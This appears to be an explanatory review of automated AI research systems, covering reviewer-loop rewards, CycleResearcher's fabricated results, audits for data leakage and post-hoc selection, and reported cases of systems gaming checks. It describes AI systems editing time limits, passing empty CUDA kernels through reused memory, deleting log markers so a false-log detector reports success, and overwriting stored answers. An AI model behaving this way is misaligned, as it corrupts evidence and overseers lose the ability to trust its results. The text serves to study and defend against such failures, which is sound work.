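The agent had accepted every LLM-written paper by the third round but was still rejecting 5% of the human-written papers in the sixth. Li and colleagues argue that it undervalued these papers. The evidence is weak, because ICLR's reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10 and the conference had accepted just one. If the bias is real, it would be harmful inside an AI scientist system, which needs papers reporting that its earlier findings don't hold up.

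### How much the revisions helped

Scores rose after one revision, from 5.79 to 6.09 for the rejected LLM-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the rejected human papers. Part of this rise would probably have happened without revision, because the team revised only papers that had scored below 6. Some of those had scored low by chance, and such papers tend to score higher when reviewed again. A second review of the unchanged papers would have shown how large this effect was, but the team doesn't report one.

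Scores from other models offer a partial check, because those models had no part in deciding which papers needed revision.

| Reviewer | Before revision | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, whose reviews guided the revision | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

Scores from the three outside models rose by 0.10 on average, a third of the rise in DeepSeek-R1's scores. The rest of DeepSeek-R1's rise could be regression to the mean, or the revisions could have tailored the papers to DeepSeek-R1 in particular. Either way, a developer who looked only at scores from the reviewer inside the loop would have overestimated the benefit.

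Two of the researchers also checked whether the revisions addressed the reviewers' complaints. They counted improvements on 81 of 174 issues, or 47%. (The counts in the paper's appendix give 194 issues, which would lower the share to 42%.) This suggests the reviews were somewhat useful, but it measures only whether the text answered a complaint, which a revision can do without improving the research. The team had already excluded 56 issues that no edit could fix, such as requests for new baselines or models. Those are often the most important complaints, and papers could pass the threshold without addressing them.

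### A writer trained on a reviewer's preferences

Other researchers have trained the model that writes the paper itself on a reviewer's preferences. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented an early example, which the 2026 survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* still uses as its main example of using reviews to reward the writer.

Weng and colleagues first trained their reviewer, CycleReviewer, by training Mistral-Large-2, an open model, on human reviews of about 4,200 papers from ICLR 2024. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of a paper, from the harshest to the most favourable, and averages their scores. On other papers from the same conference, it predicted the decision correctly 74% of the time, compared with 75% for an individual human reviewer. Its scores typically differed from the average of the other reviewers' scores by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for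 a human. A model can keep its average error low by staying near the middle of the scale, so the smaller error doesn't make CycleReviewer a better judge.

The writer, CycleResearcher, began as an open model trained on about 12,700 conference papers. It learned to produce an outline and then a full paper from a list of references. In each round of the loop:

1. The writer receives a reference list and writes three papers from it.
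2. The reviewer scores all three.
3. The software labels the highest-scoring paper as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred, and drops the third.
4. Training adjusts the writer's weights to make the preferred paper more likely relative to the dispreferred one.
5. The updated writer produces the papers for the next round.

For a reference list x, a preferred paper w and a dispreferred paper l, the training tries to minimise:

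L = −log σ( β log π(w|x)/|w| − β log π(l|x)/|l| − γ ) − λ log π(w|x)

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the writer produces paper w, |w| is the paper's length, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants β and λ set the strength of the two parts. The first part gets smaller as the preferred paper becomes more likely than the other, token for token, by more than a margin γ. The second part rewards the writer for giving the preferred paper a higher probability. Without this part, the text became repetitive and the average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

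The reviewer's scores only set which paper is w and which is l in the formula, so a win by a tenth of a point has the same influence as a win by three points. If three papers are about equally good, the reviewer's small preferences among them determine what the writer learns.

The writer also invented every experimental result, which the team says it required to speed up training. The reward could therefore depend only on whether the reported results looked convincing, not on whether the proposed method worked. Training like this could improve a writer's presentation and perhaps its ideas, but it doesn't reward accurate reporting of results.

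| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human reviewers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | Not scored |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher before preference training | 5.12 | Not scored |
| CycleResearcher after preference training | 5.36 | Not scored |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

(These are results for the 12-billion-parameter writer. The human figure for accepted papers comes from ICLR 2024's own reviewers.)

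Preference training raised the average CycleReviewer score by 0.24 points, to slightly above that of the preprints. Keeping the best of 100 papers raised it by another 1.66 points, to far above that of accepted conference papers.

Three natural language processing experts then read some of the selected papers and gave them an average score of 4.8. CycleReviewer had rated these papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, but the human scores were 1.6 points below. Much of the lead was therefore specific to the trained reviewer. The winner's curse probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

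Nobody outside the training loop confirmed that preference training helped. The experts didn't read papers the writer produced before the training, or papers that CycleReviewer hadn't selected, so their scores can't show whether the gains of 0.24 and 1.66 points came with any real improvement. The scores can't show that quality fell either, so they don't demonstrate over-optimisation.

The experts did agree with CycleReviewer that CycleResearcher's papers were better than The AI Scientist's, which they scored at 3.6. This counts in CycleResearcher's favour, but the comparison is uneven because The AI Scientist ran its experiments and CycleResearcher made up its results. A system that can invent its results can always report a clean success, so scores from people who read only the main text are not a complete check on the loop.

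### Plans trained against a rubric

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, later used a more demanding reward and tested it better in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans instead of papers, so it had no results to fabricate.

In one experiment, language models extracted a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for that goal should meet. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools, and one of its requirements was a way to decide when to stop making changes. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters was trained to write plans after seeing only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model, which also saw the requirements, graded each plan. It counted a requirement as met only if the relevant part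 of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was based on the share of requirements met, and training favoured plans that scored higher than others for the same goal.

The copy can grade plans that it couldn't have written because it has the requirements and the writer doesn't. The requirements come from people who had finished the research and learned what it needed, so the reward is linked to real work in a way that CycleReviewer's scores weren't. But they also reflect one way of solving the problem, so a good plan that takes a different approach may miss several of them.

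The model could still easily exploit the reward by writing longer plans, and in early experiments the plans grew much longer during training. A longer plan is more likely to mention something that meets each requirement, and LLM judges tend to favour length anyway. The team penalised any plan above a strict length limit but did not limit the model's reasoning beforehand. This was easy to fix because length is easy to see and measure. A drift towards plausible but impractical experiments would be harder to notice.

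Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the requirements. Because people outside the training loop confirmed the gain, this is the best evidence so far that training on a model's own grades can improve research output. For goals from medicine and other sciences, the graders were other language models, which scored the trained model's plans 12% to 22% higher in relative terms.

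Nobody carried out the plans, and Si and colleagues' experiment suggests that experts' first impressions can be a poor guide to results. Goel and colleagues see the plans as drafts for researchers to refine. A 70% preference is good support for that use, but weaker support for letting a system run the plans unattended.

### Hidden faults in working systems

The experiments described so far used simulated loops or models trained for the purpose. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two existing systems for faults that the papers they write might not reveal. They tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that takes a research idea through to a written report, without telling either system to cheat.

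The researchers invented a task that couldn't have been in the models' training data. A program had to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as whether the number of squares is even. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could design a separate test for each fault.

Each system had to choose four of twenty benchmark datasets that ranged from easy to hard. The names were random codes, but the prompt gave the best existing score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list, regardless of the list's order, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the prompt left out the existing scores. This preference may not have been an attempt to look good, since a high existing score leaves less room for an impressive improvement.

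**Data leakage.** This experiment tested whether the systems would train on the test data. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that without cheating, a program could expect at most 80% or 70% accuracy. Neither system trained on the test data in its twenty runs. But in four runs, The AI Scientist-v2 replaced the dataset with one it had made or with a subset of the original, and reported 97% to 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, with less effect on the scores. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the change, so near-perfect results appeared to come from the original benchmark. The researchers think the systems' internal feedback favours such shortcuts, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

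To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the prompt listed first. When one measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when that measure looked worse. It usually reported both when the other was listed first. In three runs it left out the first measure when that measure looked worse, but three is too few to suggest a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often using measures of its own. The researchers concluded that these choices were arbitrary but not deliberately misleading.

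*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports unprompted gaming in 30.5% of open-ended research runs and 2.9% of narrow ones.

### Choosing the winner by its test score

The fourth test is the most relevant to internal reward because it examines the judge that selects the experiment a system builds on or reports.

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training set, choose between versions on the validation set, and use the test set once at the end. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score no longer gives a fair estimate of how well the model will do on new data.

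Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects. In the ordinary condition, the experiments had the same ranking on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A judge that ignored test results would choose the same experiments in both conditions.

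| Experiment the judge chose | Agent Laboratory, ordinary | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, ordinary | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| One of the middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both judges relied on the test results, and The AI Scientist-v2's judge relied on them heavily. In almost half of the reversed trials, it chose the experiment that was worst by every measure it should have used. The developers gave the judge all the results and asked for the most promising experiment, and it selected post hoc by favoring high test scores.

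The reversed results are artificial. Experiments rarely do badly in training and very well in testing, and a careful researcher should be suspicious of one that does. Reversing the results shows that the judge uses information it shouldn't have, but not how much this inflates the results of an ordinary run.

As a rough estimate, if five methods each have a true accuracy of 75% and their errors are independent, choosing the best test score would overstate the accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test examples, 1.6 points with 1,000, and 5 points with 100. This bias is therefore minor for a short search on a large test set, but becomes serious when the test set is small or the search is long. Developers could largely prevent it by hiding the test results from the judge until the system has made its final choice.

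### What a reviewer can find in the logs

Once a system has chosen a result in this way, the paper usually contains no sign of it. Luo and colleagues measured how well an automated auditor could find faults with and without the records of the work. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it. The systems rarely leaked data or misused metrics by themselves, so the team inserted many of those faults by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each project had the fault, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

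| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it did little better than guessing, even though its instructions named the fault to look for. An ordinary reviewer gets no such hint, so a system that used one as its reward would have almost no incentive to avoid these faults. Once the auditor had the records, data leakage became the easiest fault to find, probably because the mistake is visible in the code. Post-hoc selection remained the hardest, since the auditor has to compare the reported result with everything the system tried but did not report.

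An accuracy of 74% is still too low for the auditor to screen projects automatically. It caught 78% of the faulty projects but flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct. However, it could help decide which projects a person should check, and a newer model might do considerably better with the same records.

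Outsiders can run such checks only if developers release the records. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Outsiders could therefore check most systems' code for leaked data, but they couldn't find out how many results most systems had discarded before reporting one.

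## Reported cases of systems changing their own limits, tests or logs

An auditor who can read a system's code and logs may find faults that don't appear in the paper, but only if the logs are accurate and the tests were actually run. Developers have reported research systems that edited a time limit, avoided a correctness test or produced a record of a test that never ran. Most of these reports are a paragraph or two long, and some give more detail than others.

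### The AI Scientist: time limits, relaunches and storage

In the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, a coding assistant called Aider edited the experiment code. If an experiment exceeded its two-hour limit, the software reported the time-out to Aider as an error to fix, like a crash.

In some of these cases, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reproduces one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four. In another run, the system added a command that made its script launch itself, and processes multiplied until someone intervened. In a third, it saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

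The developers noticed all this themselves, and Lu and colleagues reported it in their preprint. They describe the time-limit edits as attempts and don't report whether the longer limits took effect.

They advised users to run the system in a container, which isolates its files and processes from the rest of the computer. They also advised limiting its storage and blocking internet access except for its literature searches. A version of the *Nature* paper that Lu and colleagues posted in June 2026 still describes the system as having "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little isolation of the code it runs. But in *AI Finds A Way*, the developers recall that the code ran in a controlled sandbox. Perhaps they use the word loosely, because a sandbox provides little protection if a script can start copies of itself and fill a disk.

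*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a later research system in which AI agents conduct studies with human participants. It handles time more sensibly by letting the coding agent set its own time-out up to a fixed ceiling, so an agent that needs more time has a permitted way to get it. The software also monitors storage and enforces a hard limit.

### The AI CUDA Engineer: speed-ups without the computation

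Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025 as a system for writing faster kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. It rewrote code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, in Nvidia's CUDA framework and then searched for faster versions. The evaluation code had to check that each kernel gave the right output and measure how long it took.

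Sakana AI claimed that kernels generated by its system ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common trick that probably works in much the same way. The lab maintains KernelBench, the set of 250 tasks behind the company's published results. In the trick, the kernel does nothing, and the evaluation code reads the output from a reused region of memory. If that memory still holds the correct answer from an earlier computation, the empty kernel passes, and it runs very fast because it does no work.

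Within days, Sakana AI acknowledged the problem, saying that combining evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a news article updated on 24 February, quotes the statement.

Sakana AI's researchers later built a stricter test, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times, which eliminated more than three quarters of the apparent improvement over PyTorch. Some individual kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

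Many of these flaws were in the tasks and were unrelated to memory. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found problems with about 40 of the 250 tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them, and a kernel might return zeros and still pass. In others, the output barely changed when the random inputs did, so a kernel could pass by returning a memorised answer. The new test runs each kernel with several input sizes and starting states, and times it in more than one way.

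Lange and colleagues also added language models that check each kernel for three kinds of error before it runs. These models were right 73% to 82% of the time on sets of only 30 kernels. They only decide which kernels go on to the hardware test, where a kernel they wrongly pass still has to produce the right numbers.

Researchers still use the original archive of about 30,000 kernels, but they have to clean it first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used a language model to look for kernels that gamed the test. When the model flagged one, the researchers moved on to the next-fastest kernel for that task. They didn't rerun the kernels, so their comparison depends on the model's judgement and on Sakana AI's original timings.

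### The Darwin Gödel Machine: false logs and missing markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system changes the agent's tools and instructions but not its underlying language model. It tests each new version on coding problems and archives every version that can still edit code. It is more likely to build further versions from those with higher scores.

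In a smaller experiment, the team asked the system to fix a problem in its own logs. Language models sometimes write text that looks like the output of a tool they never used. A coding agent can do this with tests, so that its log appears to show them passing when none ran. This can also mislead later work, because each parent reads its own evaluation logs to decide what to change next.

To measure the problem, the developers added markers to the log that showed when the agent was calling a tool, and a function that used these markers to detect imitations. One version of the agent removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The function could then no longer detect imitations, so it reported success.

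Zhang and colleagues reported this themselves. Their archive records which version introduced each change, so a person can trace an edit like this one. They ran every agent in a sandbox with a strict time limit, and the system couldn't alter the procedure that selects parents. As a further safeguard, they suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. A detector that the agent couldn't edit would have prevented this failure.

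The case doesn't mean that the system's main results were fake. Its best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, the benchmark used during the search, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which was not used in that search, the same agent solved 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Gains that came only from tampering with one test would be unlikely to carry over to another.

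### Cases disclosed in 2026

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 accounts, 16 of them new. One concerns FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023 in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and other software scores them. One check compared a program's output with a correct answer stored in the computer's memory. Alex Novikov, a FunSearch researcher, told Dharna and colleagues that the system found the stored answer and changed it to one that was easier to match. Over time, the team noticed this and several other tricks, such as returning complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. Novikov doesn't describe what the team changed in response.

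This does little to undermine FunSearch's best-known result, on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. Anyone can check a proposed set without a stored answer by looking for three points in a line.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked. The break-in happened during a cyber evaluation, not a research project.

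### Debugging, or an early warning

The time-limit edits are the best-known of these cases, and people disagree about what they mean. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety. In *AI Finds A Way*, the developers describe "sneaky ways to run code for longer". "Sneaky" implies that the system had some understanding that it wasn't supposed to change the limit, and the published accounts don't establish that.

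The edits could just as well be ordinary debugging. Aider's job was to change the script until it ran without errors, and the time-out was reported as an error. Programmers often raise a time limit that stops a long job, and this would seem sneaky only if they had been told not to. The developers' account mentions no such instruction.

The other episodes also look more like clumsy programming than an attempt to escape control. Saving too many checkpoints gained the system nothing, and the script that kept launching itself crashed. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Beel and colleagues found that the system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code.

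The freedom to edit code also led to useful repairs. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder for one of their research topics, and every run that produced a paper found and fixed the mistake. A program that fixes whatever stops its script may treat a time limit the same way it treats a missing folder.

Debugging therefore seems the better explanation for the 2024 cases, but it is still a concern. A limit matters most when the program would get further without it, and if an agent treats every obstacle as a bug, the limit will fail in those cases whether or not the agent understands why it exists. A more capable agent would also be better at removing limits. The developers say that these attempts were easy to spot and patch, but that those of a more capable and devious agent might not be.

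The Darwin Gödel Machine's change is harder to explain as debugging, since its instructions prohibited it. The system may have lost track of the instruction while rewriting a lot of code, as language models sometimes do. But selection could make such a lapse permanent, because if the detector's score counts towards choosing parents, a version that disables the detector will tend to have more descendants than one that actually reduces false logs a little. The AI Scientist's time-limit edits had no comparable way to spread, because the system didn't select or train its coding assistant for making them.

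An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give agents a job that can't finish within the time limit, tell half of them that the limit is deberate, and let all of them request more time. If the instruction stopped the edits, the agents had probably misunderstood what the limit was for. If agents still edited the limit when they could have asked for more time, that would be more worrying, especially if they left the change out of their notes.

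Developers also can't treat every surprise as a violation. *AI Finds A Way* describes a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote to design quantum optics experiments. He gave it parts that he assumed could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, and it found a design with ten. Krenn and his adviser spent days working out why, and found that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s. The limit was only Krenn's assumption, and the result held up when physicists examined it, unlike an empty kernel that passes a speed test.

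### Changing the judge's opinion or changing the evidence

A system can raise its score by influencing the judge's opinion or by altering what produces the evidence, including the test code, stored answers, data and logs.

*AI Finds A Way* describes two systems that influenced their judges. One of them, ACES, tries to fill an archive with programming puzzles that need different combinations of skills. One language model writes each puzzle and its solution, and another reads the code and labels the skills required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments claiming that simple scripts needed advanced skills, and the labeller included those skills in its labels. The archive appeared diverse, although most of the puzzles didn't match their labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller.

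The other system, Rainbow Teaming, searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe responses. An automated classifier scored the responses, and the search found prompts that made the classifier label safe responses as unsafe. These useless prompts then filled the archive. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, said they switched to a judge that compares responses, which was more resistant. This is weak evidence in favour of tournaments like Co-Scientist's, but the account contains no figures.

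In both cases the evidence was still there. The puzzle code hadn't changed, so a better judge could reread it and label it correctly. The same is true of a paper with an overconfident abstract, if its results are real.

A better judge can still be wrong when a system has changed the evidence. If a program overwrites the stored answer, as in FunSearch, a wrong output will pass even a perfect comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers and the AI CUDA Engineer's skipped check had a similar effect, as did The AI Scientist-v2's dataset swaps in tests by Luo and colleagues. Their auditor judged projects more accurately when it had logs and code, but false logs could remove that advantage or make the auditor more confident in a wrong verdict.

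Persuading the judge and tampering with the tests are problems that need different protections. Developers can guard against persuasion by hiding the system's description of its own work from the judge, or by using several judges with different blind spots. To prevent tampering, they need to run the tests in a separate process that the system can't write to, keep the correct answers where it can't access them, and have outside software write the logs. These are ordinary security measures that don't depend on how clever the judge is. They won't fix a badly designed test, because a kernel that returns zeros can pass without tampering if the correct outputs are nearly zero.

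The risk also depends on what a system can change. In its original form, Co-Scientist ran no experiments, so its tournament had no test code or experimental logs to alter, and its main weakness was its reliance on the judge's opinion. The AI Scientist writes and runs code, so it is exposed to tampering as well as to the weakness of relying on a judge's opinion. Extending the time limit could make a comparison unfair if one method trains for four hours and the other for two, though it doesn't falsify evidence by itself.

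### What case reports leave out

These are case reports, so they give little idea of how common the behaviour is. Lu and colleagues generated hundreds of papers and describe these episodes as happening "in one run", "in another run" and "in some cases". If a team inspects all 500 of its runs, it has a 92% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 200 at least once, and is practically certain to see one that occurs in one run in 20. In either case, the team could truthfully write that the behaviour happened in some runs, although the second rate is ten times the first.

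Developers are also more likely to notice failures with extreme results, such as nearly a terabyte of checkpoints or a hundredfold speed-up. If a kernel had skipped part of its work and run only 8% faster, people might have accepted it as a modest success. The known cases may therefore be more extreme than typical ones, and the total number of cases could be much larger.

What the public learns about these episodes depends on what developers publish and where. The 2024 preprint describes them in a paragraph on unsafe code execution. The limitations section of the *Nature* paper by Lu and colleagues covers weak ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations, but not these episodes. The list of limitations in Sakana AI's announcement also omits them. The June 2026 version includes them again. Someone who read only the main text of the *Nature* article wouldn't learn about them, though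 this isn't concealment, since the preprint is public.

Similarly, the main text of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, while an appendix describes the removed markers. Both can be true if "malicious" means intending harm, but the main text is more reassuring when read without the appendix. Novikov's account of the altered answer appeared about three years after FunSearch.

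Three of the four systems with altered limits, tests or logs came from Sakana AI or its collaborators, who published code, kernels and unflattering details. An outside user could find the memory exploit only because the kernels were available. A company that released nothing would have fewer reported cases, so it would be unfair to conclude that these systems cheat more than others.

*AI Finds A Way* selects accounts for being surprising and leaves out most tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so its cases may not be representative. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both this collection and the papers on The AI Scientist, so the collection's account of the time-limit edits adds detail but isn't independent confirmation.

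To estimate how common such behaviour is, researchers need to count it across a defined set of runs, as Huang, Xu and colleagues did for unprompted gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does the same across thousands of runs, with three leading models and five agent designs. The agents improve code against a test that takes little compute, while the researchers score the same code on real tasks that the agents can't see. Developers could make their case reports more useful by stating how many runs they did and how many of those someone inspected.
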